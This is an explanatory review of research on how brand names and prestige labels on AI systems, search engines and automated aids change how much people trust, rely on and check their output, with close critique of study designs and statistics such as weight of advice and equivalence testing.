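# How brand and prestige labels on AI systems change how closely users check them

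## What is a label effect, and how is checking measured?

AI systems usually come with a name. A chatbot may be presented as a large company's flagship, a cheaper "mini" version, or a specialist medical or legal product, though some appear on websites unnamed. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns to write from vast amounts of text and sometimes produces fluent statements that are false. People who plan to act on an answer can accept it or check it first. Research on brand and prestige labels examines how much the name alone affects that decision, and whether it affects anything besides opinions.

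A label effect is a difference in some outcome between people who get the same content, or use the same system, under different labels. For example, a researcher could show two large groups the same chatbot answer about whether ibuprofen is safe alongside a blood-pressure drug. One group sees the answer under the name of a famous company's newest model, and the other sees it under "Health Helper", a name they don't recognize. If the first group rates the answer higher, follows it more often or opens fewer sources before acting, that difference is a label effect. The groups need to be large because two individuals might respond differently for reasons unrelated to the label.

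A label here means anything users are told about a system's name, version, maker, origin or specialism, as distinct from what the system does. Accurate labels count too, because the name "GPT-5" may have an effect even when the interface displaying it runs GPT-5.

### What a label can vary

Some labels indicate a model's rank within its family. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a study of energy disclosures for AI, notes that OpenAI and Google mark performance tiers with words such as "pro", "mini" and "flash". A prestige label is one that presents a system as high in rank, such as "flagship", "expert" or "state of the art".

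A brand label names a company or product, real or invented, and often indicates a country. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had Americans debate with the same OpenAI model under the name "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both introductions included the words "state-of-the-art", which kept the rank constant while the country changed.

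A label can also suggest specialism. A user could believe that "a chatbot for tax law" is suited to that job while thinking it weak at everything else. Finally, a label can attribute advice to a machine or to a person, the comparison in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021). These studies are useful for their methods, but their results do not carry over to brands, because a preference for a human adviser over a machine does not show which machine someone would check.

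In practice, a model's name appears with other information about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, introduced each model on a page that gave its name, release year, knowledge cutoff and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to other models in its family. Any effect could only be attributed to the whole page, so a study like this can't show what effect the name alone would have had.

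### Holding the content fixed

The standard way to isolate a label effect is the identical-content design, in which the researcher keeps the advice or the system the same and randomises only the label. Randomising is necessary because people who choose a famous chatbot may already differ from those who choose an obscure one in income, experience with AI, or how careful they are.

Comparing real products cannot isolate a label effect, because their outputs differ as well as their names. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants rated posts that various models had rewritten. Posts from Gemma3:4b, a small Google model, scored 0.18 points lower on trustworthiness than posts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the posts had been labeled with the models' names, a gap like that would combine the effects of reputation and writing.

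The same difficulty affects a careful laboratory experiment from Osaka. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, showed them an estimate from ChatGPT or from a fellow student, and let them revise their own. The students moved much further towards ChatGPT's estimates. But ChatGPT and the fellow students had given different estimates, so the gap cannot be attributed to the source's name alone. The two sets of advice were almost equally accurate on average (0.721 against 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which makes the name a plausible part of the explanation, though their patterns of error could still have differed.

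Readers can guess a source from the wording alone, because people have ideas about how an AI sounds. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) therefore varied the writing style and the source label separately. The researchers wrote each piece of advice in three styles, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some of the 285 American participants saw the advice labeled with the matching source, some with a wrong source, and some with no source.

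The identical-content design has two versions. In one, all participants read the same fixed text. In the other, they all chat live with the same model, but people who expect it to be brilliant may type different requests and so get different answers. These differences are part of the label effect because the label caused them, but they make it harder to explain why the final ratings differ.

Researchers also face a trade-off when choosing the name. A real name comes with its actual reputation, but putting it on a different system deceives participants, some of whom may notice. An invented name avoids that problem but has no history, so it is a poor substitute for the name of a product someone has used every day for years.

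### From opinion to checking

Researchers record several outcomes in these experiments, some much closer to behaviour than others. Rated trust is the furthest from behaviour. It is an attitude, which participants usually report as a number on a scale. Intention to rely is one step closer, because participants predict what they would do. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* has separate seven-point items for trust and intended reliance. Separating them is good practice, but neither item measures whether participants act on the advice.

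Reliance means acting on a system's advice, and it can differ from trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students placed more trust in human experts but relied more on AI, partly because asking a machine was socially easier. To observe reliance, most experimenters use the judge–advisor framework, which comes from the psychology of human advice and is described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees advice from the "advisor", and gives a final answer. With multiple-choice questions, the researcher can count how often people agree with the advice or switch to it.

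With numbers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and gives a final answer of 50, they have moved 10 of a possible 20, so the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice, 1 if they adopt it fully, negative if they move away from it (a final answer of 35 would give −0.25) and above 1 if they overshoot it. In the main experiment by Fu and Hanaki, the average weight was 0.59 for ChatGPT's advice and 0.33 for advice from fellow students.

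The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 of their 2,610 observations for that reason but kept the negative values. A small gap between the first estimate and the advice can also produce a weight that is mostly noise. For example, a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 43 give a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore leaves out gaps below five units and limits all values to the range from 0 to 1. Choices like these shift the average, so weights from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

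An average weight can also hide what people did. If half the participants adopt the advice fully and half ignore it, the mean is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway toward it. For this reason, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* reports separately whether people changed their answers at all and how much they changed them if they did.

Giving advice a high weight may be reasonable, since the advice may be right. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, so researchers need to know the true answer to detect it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave some participants an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback on their answers, people came round to its view in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for an assistant that was always right, so they were evidently not sorting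 good advice from bad. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. A prestigious label could easily reduce one of these errors while increasing the other.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that some people would have made the system's mistake without its advice. Counting them as overreliant wrongly attributes their error to the advice. To distinguish them from people the advice misled, researchers must record each person's answer before showing the advice.

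None of these measures records checking. Someone who looks up a figure, finds that the advice was right and adopts it has a weight of advice of 1, as does someone who adopts it without checking it. Verification, or checking, is the effort a person puts into testing an answer before using it, for instance by opening a source or paying for a fact-check. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate attempted from successful verification, because people may look for an error and still miss it. They also separate both from skepticism, the suspicion that an answer might need checking. All eighteen studies in their review table examine reliance, but only six examine verification. They call the effect of branded interfaces on users' judgement "understudied".

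Researchers who do measure checking have several ways to go about it, of unequal quality:

- The cheapest is to ask. A survey can separate whether people check at all from how many kinds of source they use, as *Alignment Debt* (2025) does, but people's accounts of their own diligence deserve some doubt.
- Conversation logs capture follow-up questions. They leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely out of sight, a limit that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) acknowledges, and a search in another browser tab leaves no trace in the chat.
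- Interaction logs from an experiment go further. For *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), the researchers recorded whether participants followed the links that the model supplied or searched the internet on their own.
- A browser extension can log every page a participant opens. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, built one because they considered earlier yes-or-no self-reports too noisy. Links from the chatbot itself made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that their 199 participants visited, so a study that counted clicks on citations alone would have missed nearly all of that checking.

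A page log is far better evidence about checking than a trust score, although even a log shows only that a page was open, not that anyone read it.

How closely people check a system depends on the harm an error could do, as well as on how much they trust it. A pharmacist may trust a reference chatbot more than she trusts most colleagues. She passes on its answer when a friend wonders how long aspirin has been on sale, but checks the formulary when a doctor wants a dose for a child. She trusts the chatbot equally in both cases, but a wrong dose could do serious harm.

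Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but added that a university essay called for checking. Another explained not checking by saying, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable". A name may therefore lead some people directly to check less, while the task may matter more to others.

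Studies also disagree on whether people who trust chatbots more check them less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users how far they trust a chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting. The correlation between the two was 0.01, where 0 means no straight-line relation and −1 would mean that more trust always goes with less checking. Yazan and colleagues, who recorded pages instead of asking about habits, found that people with more trust in chatbots checked less. Neither result is decisive. Pyae used a single question for each attitude, and most respondents were young and technically trained. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, which may itself have influenced the answers. Still, the disagreement is reason enough not to treat a trust rating as a measure of checking.

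### How big is an effect, and when is it absent?

Rating scales differ between studies, so researchers often convert a difference into Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores within the groups). In a study by Morabito and colleagues, people rated a model's intelligence out of 7 before using it. Those who had seen it described as stronger than it was gave an average of 5.46, and those who had seen it described as weaker gave 4.79. The standard deviation was about 1.01, so d = 0.67 / 1.01, or about 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group rated the model higher than roughly three quarters of the second group did. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though a small effect on a dangerous decision can matter more than a large one on a star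 rating.

Results near zero need more care, because a study may be too small to show whether a label affects checking. Suppose 20 of 50 people open a source under a plain label, and 15 of 50 do so under a famous one. These data are compatible with a drop of almost 30 percentage points, and also with a small rise. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.3, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would be a mistake to report that the label had no effect. Lakens (2017) complained in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often make this mistake, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, still count it among the most widespread misreadings in science.

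Equivalence testing can show that a difference is too small to matter, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, say five percentage points in either direction, and then runs two tests, one for a larger drop and one for a larger rise. If the data rule out both, the effect is small enough to neglect. For example, the data would pass if 40% of 2,000 people checked under the plain label and 39% of another 2,000 checked under the famous one.

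Much depends on the chosen limit. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example in which the limit is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is the point at which patients with back pain start to feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". For checking, the limit would have to be based on the harm an unchecked error can do, so a five-point difference may be trivial for restaurant tips but serious for drug doses.

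Liu and colleagues ran equivalence tests on their nationality labels and calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Their null results are therefore stronger evidence of no effect than a non-significant p-value alone would be. Pyae's correlation of 0.01 is weaker evidence of no association. Its margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.17, which rules out a moderate tendency for trusting users to check less but not a slight one, so Pyae claims "no detectable association" rather than independence.

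## What did studies of search engines and "expert" machines find?

Experiments that change a machine's name but keep its content the same are older than chatbots. In the 2000s, web researchers swapped the logos on pages of search results, and psychologists studying automation described the same detection aid as either impressive or poor.

### The same results under different logos

By 2007 a handful of search engines had most of the traffic, although studies had found that the major engines performed about equally well. Two teams asked whether brand names could be part of the reason. Bailey, Thomas and Hawking, in *Does brandname influence perceived search result quality?*, used Yahoo!, Google and an invented name, "WebKumara". Jansen, Zhang and Zhang, in *Brand Awareness and the Evaluation of Search Results*, ran four queries on Google, removed everything that identified Google from the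 result pages, and put the same links under the logos of Google, Yahoo!, MSN Live Search and AI2RS, an in-house engine with no public reputation.

The 32 participants, aged 18 to 25 and recruited at an American university, worked through all four queries in varying order. They searched as they normally would while thinking aloud. Afterwards they went back, opened every link they had skipped, and judged how relevant each page was. An engine's score is roughly the share of its links that they found relevant:

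| Query | Yahoo! | Google | MSN | AI2RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camping mexico | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| laser removal | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| manufactured home | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| techno music | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Yahoo! scored 15.3% above the overall average and AI2RS scored 10.3% below it, which accounts for the headline gap of 25%. According to *Branding matters* (2007), a news item about the experiment, searchers "overwhelmingly favored" Yahoo! and Google.

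The scores don't support that for Google. It scored 0.7% above average, and only because of one query, "manufactured home". On the other three, participants rated the same links lower under Google's logo than under the unknown one. Familiarity doesn't explain the ranking either, since 31 of the 32 participants named Google as an engine they used and only 10 named Yahoo!. The 128 page views were spread over 16 combinations of name and query, so each score in the table comes from about eight people, and one or two harsh raters could change it a lot.

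Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2008) reported the same scores with a significance test in *The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance*. They found no significant differences between the engines but still called the differences "dramatic". The experiment is weak evidence that a name changes relevance ratings, and it is far too small to rule out an effect.

In the 2008 paper, Jansen and colleagues also made an early suggestion that a name might affect checking. They wrote that people were "more engaged in the searching process" with lesser-known engines, and "choosier" about their links. They based the second remark on the links that participants chose to open themselves. Participants rated 64% of those links relevant under the AI2RS name, against 67% for Yahoo!, 69% for Google and 71% for MSN. The lower figure for AI2RS could mean that people judged pages more strictly under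 the unknown name, or that they clicked less selectively and so opened more poor pages. The paper doesn't report how many links people opened under each name, which would help to separate these explanations.

### Expert and novice machines

The second line of research concerned machines that advise people at work, for instance by flagging a suspicious bag. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) used "pedigree" to mean the standing the experimenter gives an adviser, either "expert" or "novice". The "expert" label conveys prestige without naming a brand.

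Madhavan tested the effect of an adviser's pedigree with a luggage-screening task, and published an article on it with Douglas Wiegmann in 2007. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009) describes the experiment. In 200 trials, participants tried to stop simulated bags that contained contraband. A person or a machine advised them, and the researchers introduced this adviser as an expert or a novice. Under both labels, the advice was right 70% of the time for some groups and 90% for others.

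When the advice was right 70% of the time, participants had about 60 chances in 200 trials to notice a mistake. At first they followed the "expert" machine more than the "novice" one. By the end they followed the "novice" more and believed it was more reliable, although the two machines were equally reliable. When the advice was right 90% of the time, participants still thought the "expert" was more reliable, so the prestigious label backfired only when errors were frequent.

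The "expert" machine finished behind the other one, which suggests that participants counted each of its errors more heavily. If they had simply replaced the label with their own experience, they would have ended up treating the two machines alike. The usual explanation is what Dzindolet and colleagues called the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine will perform without fault. People easily remember errors that violate this expectation, and the word "expert" raises the expectation further.

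Madhavan's comparison of "expert" machines with "expert" humans fits this account. Once the machines began to make errors, participants' reliance on them dropped significantly relative to their reliance on the humans, from whom people presumably expect some mistakes. Yet participants always reported more trust in the machines, so the trust ratings alone would not have shown the drop in reliance.

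### Does the penalty for errors always appear?

Spain looked for the same penalty in a different task and did not find it. Participants saw a simulated radar image for one second and then decided whether it had contained an enemy target. An aid indicated a possible target and gave its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%. These figures were accurate. For example, three quarters of the images given 75% confidence contained a target.

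Half of the aided participants read that their aid was "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR", which came from a top military research firm in Washington and was already in use in the Middle East. The other half read that theirs was "CONTRAST DETECTOR", from a small technical college in the Midwest. The two aids performed identically. Spain excluded nine of the 115 participants for giving the same answer throughout, which left 80 with an aid and 26 without one.

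The label had a large effect on trust before the task began. On a seven-point scale, initial trust averaged 4.82 for the "expert" and 3.64 for the "novice" (d of about 1.1). The effect on behaviour was smaller. Participants reported a target in 58% of aided trials with the "expert" and 52% with the "novice". In images that had no target, they still reported one 51% of the time with the "expert" and 45% with the "novice", which is overreliance. The "expert" label made participants readier to report a target whether or not one was there, but it did not significantly change their total scores.

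Trust and compliance fell over the session under both labels, and Spain found no significantly faster fall for the "expert". One possible reason is the confidence display. Madhavan and Wiegmann's aid displayed only "present" or "absent", so its errors were unambiguous, whereas users who see 50% confidence already know the aid may be wrong. Spain also reviews a 2008 warehouse experiment by Mayer, whose result fell between these two. People depended more on a system with a glowing description, but only during the first session.

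Spain's questionnaires cast some doubt on the null result. After the sessions, average trust was 3.31 for the "expert" and 2.84 for the "novice", down about 1.5 and 0.8 points from the initial ratings. Spain did not test this comparison, and the two sets of ratings may not have been scored in the same way. If the pattern is real, experience removed much of the label's advantage but did not reverse it. The claim that errors reduce trust more when an adviser has a prestigious label therefore rests mainly on the luggage task, and it may hold only for advisers that express no doubt.

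### When people cannot judge for themselves

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, ran the radar task with 41 students and found that the label mattered with poor images but had no significant effect with clear ones. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50%, participants reported a target in 15.7 of 24 trials under the "expert" label and 12.8 under the "novice" label. The two radar experiments are too similar to confirm each other independently, but the result makes sense because people who could see the target had less reason to rely on the aid's reputation. A chatbot user who asks about an unfamiliar point of tax law may be in a similar position to someone looking at a poor image.

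Following the "expert" more was not always a mistake. Spain counted compliance as optimal when people said "target" as often as the aid's confidence implied, so 75% of the time at 75% confidence. With poor images, participants said it 82% of the time for the "expert", and Spain classed this as over-compliance. But they could hardly tell targets from other objects in those images, and each correct answer earned a point while each wrong one lost a point. Someone who learns nothing from the image does best by always saying "target" at 75% confidence, which is right 75% of the time. Saying it at random in 75% of trials is right less often:

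0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

At a rate of 82%, the figure is 0.66. Here the label pushed people towards a higher score. At 25% confidence, where the same person's best policy is never to say "target", any extra compliance would have lowered their score.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) examined how people choose between conflicting suggestions from a human and a machine. *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019) added pedigree to a task with two advisers. In that task, 200 participants made eight decisions about where to send a military convoy, using intelligence on past attacks and roadside bombs, and the human and automated sources disagreed in two of them. Participants tended to side with the human unless the machine's pedigree was far higher. A machine's prestige label may therefore have to be much stronger than a competing human's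 before it changes whom people believe.

### How far the results carry over to chatbots

None of these experiments measured checking. The search study came closest, because its participants could open the links. But its relevance scores come from a procedure in which everyone eventually opened every link, so the scores cannot show whether a famous name would have led people to open fewer. Checking was impossible in the radar task because the image had disappeared by the time the advice arrived. Participants could only compare the advice with their memory of a one-second glimpse.

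The labels were also blunter than most product names. Participants with the "novice" radar aid read that its algorithms were "relatively ineffective" and that it did not meet the standard for military systems, which gave anyone who believed this a good reason to follow it less. A name such as "mini" only suggests a lower rank, so its effect could well be weaker. The search engine experiment was more realistic on this point because the engines had real reputations, but it was also the one that found no significant differences.

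A third difference is how easily people find out about errors. Participants in the radar task learned after every trial whether their decision had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may never find out that the answer was wrong, and an error that nobody notices cannot reduce trust in a prestigious system. A chatbot can also add reasons, sources and replies to follow-up questions, while a detection aid gives a one-line verdict. These additions give a careful user more to check, but fluent reasons may also persuade a user that checking is unnecessary. Experiments with one-line aids can't show which effect is stronger.

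An older experiment used a task closer to checking. In 1999, as Spain recounts, Dijkstra asked people to decide on sentences in three law cases, using an attorney's notes and advice from an "expert" computer system. The notes were always right and the computer was always wrong, so participants who compared the two carefully had a chance to catch the error. Many followed the computer anyway, and they put in less mental effort than those who relied on the notes. But no second group saw the same advice under a plainer name, so Dijkstra could not tell how much of the lost effort was due to the word "expert" and how much to having a ready-made answer.

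## Does naming a stronger model change how people use the same system?

Morabito and colleagues' chatbot study made the comparison that Dijkstra's experiment lacked. Each of the 162 participants worked with one of six language models after reading a description of that model, a weaker one or a stronger one. The researchers recorded what people thought of the model, how they wrote to it and what they made with it.

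A model's description can affect how people use it because they find it hard to tell models apart by their output. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had people look for matches to historical portraits, using either a face-recognition model from 2017 or its 2021 successor. The researchers did not tell participants which model they had, or whether it had changed since the previous search. Participants had trouble noticing the changes and formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

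### One model, several descriptions

Morabito and colleagues used three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic, and ranked each family by public benchmarks. They paired every model with the description of each model in its family. A model is oversold if the user reads about a stronger one, and undersold if the user reads about a weaker one.

| Model actually running | Described as GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 | Described as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 | Described as GPT-5 or Claude 4 |
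|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

Each cell of the table held 18 people, nine per family, so there were 54 oversold, 54 matched and 54 undersold participants. All were American crowdworkers with long records of approved work.

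The landing page discussed earlier gave the model's name, release year and scores, so the study tests all three together. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's rank on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Participants had to pass a three-question check before starting, so they had all taken in the description, whereas someone who sees a model's name in a menu may ignore it.

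Everyone did the same three tasks in the same order, with at least five minutes on each and a $10 bonus for the best entry. They first tried to recreate a target picture. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew every picture, so the assigned model only rewrote the request. Next they wrote to a "Dr. Rogers" to apply for a job selling office furniture. Finally they made up funny phrases for the acronyms BLMPF, CRTW and YOLD. For YOLD, a high-scoring entry included "Your Orientation Lacks Direction" and a low-scoring one included "Yacht Owl Lemon Dog".

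### Ratings before and after use

Before and after the tasks, participants rated how intelligent the model seemed from 1 to 7, using word pairs such as "foolish" and "sensible", and rated its usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings before use, along with two results from the acronym task.

| Average | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence before use (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
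| Usefulness and ease before use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Acronym task: expectations met (1–3) | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |
| Acronym task: similarity to the model's wording (0–1) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Initial ratings also differed in expected usefulness (d = 0.43), though less than in perceived intelligence (d = 0.66). Nobody had used the model yet, so its real quality cannot explain either gap. The researchers did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons. After a correction for the six comparisons of initial ratings, the intelligence gap (p = 0.0009) would still be clearly significant, but the usefulness gap (p = 0.029) would not be significant.

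It is unclear whether praise raised the ratings or faint praise lowered them. The matched group's intelligence ratings were closer to the oversold group's, but its usefulness ratings were closer to the undersold group's.

According to the paper's description of its procedure, participants took the first survey before they saw the landing page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. This order is probably a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, participants see the page first, and the survey question about what they expect of "this chatbot" would make little sense to someone who had read nothing about it. A gap this large would also arise by chance in only about one in a thousand random assignments. Still, all the study's conclusions about initial impressions depend on the page having come first.

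After the three tasks, undersold participants rated their model higher than before and oversold participants rated theirs lower. Matched participants also lowered their ratings slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that experience narrowed the gap but did not close it. The evidence for narrowing is good. They fitted a regression of this form:

change in rating = a + b × (real tier) + c × (real tier − described tier)

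For people who used the same real model, the last term varies only with the description. The coefficient c therefore compares people who used the same model but read different descriptions, as an identical-content design should. It was positive on both scales, so people who had read a more flattering description of the same model lowered their ratings more, or raised them less.

The claim that a gap remained is harder to assess, because the paper gives no group averages after use and does not test the difference between them. Readers can't tell whether half of the original gap remained or a tenth of it. Oversold participants had weaker models on average, so if real quality affected ratings at all, it should have lowered theirs. Any lead they kept would therefore understate the effect of the description. But the study took a single session, so even a clear gap at the end would be weak evidence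 about people who use a model every day.

General experience with chatbots did not seem to protect people from the description's effect, which did not vary significantly with how often participants used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them. The margins of error are wide enough to include a modest difference, so this is weak evidence that experienced users and beginners are equally susceptible.

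### Did the quality of the work change people's minds?

The paper's title, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, draws on an analysis of why ratings changed. Morabito and colleagues compared three possible predictors: the graded quality of a participant's work; whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded expectations on each task; and self-efficacy, here meaning people's confidence that they can do the task with the chatbot.

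Graded quality hardly predicted the change in ratings. Its standardised coefficients, which can be read like correlations here, were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, compared with 0.47 and 0.50 for meeting expectations and 0.47 and 0.36 for growing confidence. The authors infer that people's opinion of a model changes because of their experience of using it, not because of its output.

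That goes too far. With 162 people, a coefficient of 0.11 has a margin of error from about −0.05 to 0.26, so a modest link with quality is still possible. The quality scores were also noisy, and noise in a predictor shrinks its coefficient. Expectations and impressions are both opinions that the same person gave about the same chatbot within the same hour, so a strong correlation between them is not surprising. Participants whose confidence grew more also tended to produce better work (r = 0.21, p = 0.008). Good output may have improved people's opinion of the model by making them more confident, and a separate regression for each predictor would miss that indirect effect.

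The results on expectations do suggest that overselling has a practical downside. On the acronym task, undersold participants were the most pleasantly surprised, averaging 2.37 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for oversold participants and 1.98 for matched participants. But undersold participants also had the best models, so good acronyms may explain part of their surprise. On the job application, the groups hardly differed, with averages from 2.26 to 2.30.

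Morabito and colleagues also warn that public leaderboards based on users' preferences partly measure expectations. This warning applies best when voters know which model they are judging, but LMArena hides the models' names until people have voted.

### How people worked with the model

The results on behaviour are the most relevant to checking. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent the most messages, wrote the shortest ones and left the least time between them. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and left more time between them.

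The researchers also had a small Claude model sort messages as directive or collaborative. Directive messages, such as "Try again" and "Something funnier", tell the model to do something without engaging with its last reply. A message like "I liked the animal theme, keep that but make it funnier" is collaborative because it builds on the reply. On the acronym task, undersold participants wrote markedly more collaborative messages than oversold participants. On the other two tasks, the proportion of collaborative messages varied little with the description.

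Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description. On their account, people who expected a brilliant model kept asking for a brilliant answer that it failed to give, while people who expected a poor one did more of the thinking themselves. That is plausible, but the groups also used different models. Of the 54 oversold participants, 36 used a bottom-tier model and 18 used a middle-tier one. Among undersold participants, 36 used a top-tier model and 18 used a middle-tier one. If GPT-3.5 writes duller acronyms than GPT-5, its users have more reason to type "try again", regardless of how the model was described.

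The authors adjust for which model people actually used when they analyse changes in ratings and the quality of the work. Their comparisons of message counts, message lengths, prompting styles and copying show no such adjustment. These comparisons therefore do not test the paper's statement that the same model produced different behaviour under different descriptions.

The actual model can change how people write prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,893 people had ten tries at recreating a target picture. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the stronger DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically, and told nobody which one they had. People with the ordinary DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2, and the difference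 grew over successive tries. They also reused or refined their earlier prompts more often.

This looks much like the behaviour of the undersold participants, who mostly had stronger models, wrote longer messages and built more on what had come before. The parallel isn't exact, because an image generator with no memory differs from a conversational model. Morabito and colleagues also found that their groups behaved most alike on the picture task, where the assigned model mattered least. This fits well with the real model affecting behaviour, but they offer two other explanations. The picture task came first and the acronym task last, so the description's effect may have grown during the session. Or a description may matter more in open-ended tasks, where success depends heavily on the user's own ideas. Because the order was fixed, the study cannot separate these explanations.

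The automatic sorting of messages adds some uncertainty. Three people who labelled a sample of 100 messages agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The Claude model's agreement with their majority view was lower, at 0.27. The authors argue that such errors can only make a difference between groups harder to detect, because the Claude model was not told which description each person had seen. But it was shown the start of the reply that came before each message. The mix of real models that wrote those replies differed between groups, so the errors may have differed too.

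### Did oversold users copy more?

People who submit a model's words unchanged may be checking them less closely. The researchers compared each participant's acronyms with the most similar message the model had sent. They measured similarity with Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, rescaled so that 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.32 for oversold participants and 0.17 for undersold ones (p = 0.001).

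The matched group makes this harder to interpret. Its average of 0.149 was the lowest of the three, though one might expect people with an accurate description to fall in between. In fact the design makes a precise prediction. Let b, m and t stand for the average similarity among users of bottom-, middle- and top-tier models, and assume for the moment that descriptions have no effect. The expected averages are then:

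- oversold: (2b + m) / 3
- matched: (b + m + t) / 3
- undersold: (m + 2t) / 3

Whatever the values of b, m and t, the matched average would be exactly halfway between the other two, or about 0.245. The same is true if only the described tier matters, or if the two effects simply add up. The actual figure was well below that, by about two and a half standard errors according to a rough calculation from the published p-value, which is more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the mismatch itself matters, and people who expect a strong model but get a weak one behave in a way that neither fact alone would predict. For instance, they might give up and submit whatever is on the screen.

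A duller explanation is that the measure depends on how long the model's replies are. "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films" has 28 characters. If the model replies with that phrase alone and the participant submits it, the similarity is 1. If the phrase is one of ten in a 280-character list, and the participant copies it just as faithfully, the usual formula gives

1 − 252/280 = 0.1

More people will therefore seem to copy a model that gives one suggestion than a model that gives ten. Reply length could differ between real models, or between short and long requests. Participants who were oversold on the model also sent more messages and so received more replies, which gave each submission more chances to closely match one.

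The data could help separate the effect of the description from that of the real model, because the researchers varied the two independently. They could run the same kind of regression on behaviour that they ran on ratings. A simpler check would compare only the people who used middle-tier models, of whom 18 were oversold, 18 matched and 18 undersold. With groups that small, though, it would reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation. For now, we can say that behaviour differed between the groups, but not how much of the difference was due to the description.

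Even a clean result would be only indirect evidence of how closely people check AI output. Participants who were told the model was stronger than it was may have edited less, but they asked for more new attempts, so they were not simply putting in less effort. An acronym also contains no facts to look up.

### Did the description affect the quality of the work?

GPT-5 graded every submission from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task, and the researchers averaged three rounds of grading. They then estimated the effects of the real model and the description together. The quality of the work clearly rose with the real model's tier, with a coefficient of 0.44 per tier (p = 0.0005). The coefficient for each step up in the description, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, was 0.14 and not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

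Morabito and colleagues also say that the description did not affect quality, but the evidence for this is weaker. A coefficient of 0.14 with that p-value has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.38, and the upper end is close to the effect of one step in the real model's tier. The interval is so wide partly because the design gave oversold people weaker models and undersold people stronger ones. The two predictors therefore have a correlation of −0.67, which makes their effects hard to separate. An equivalence test would have failed for any limit a reader is likely to find reasonable.

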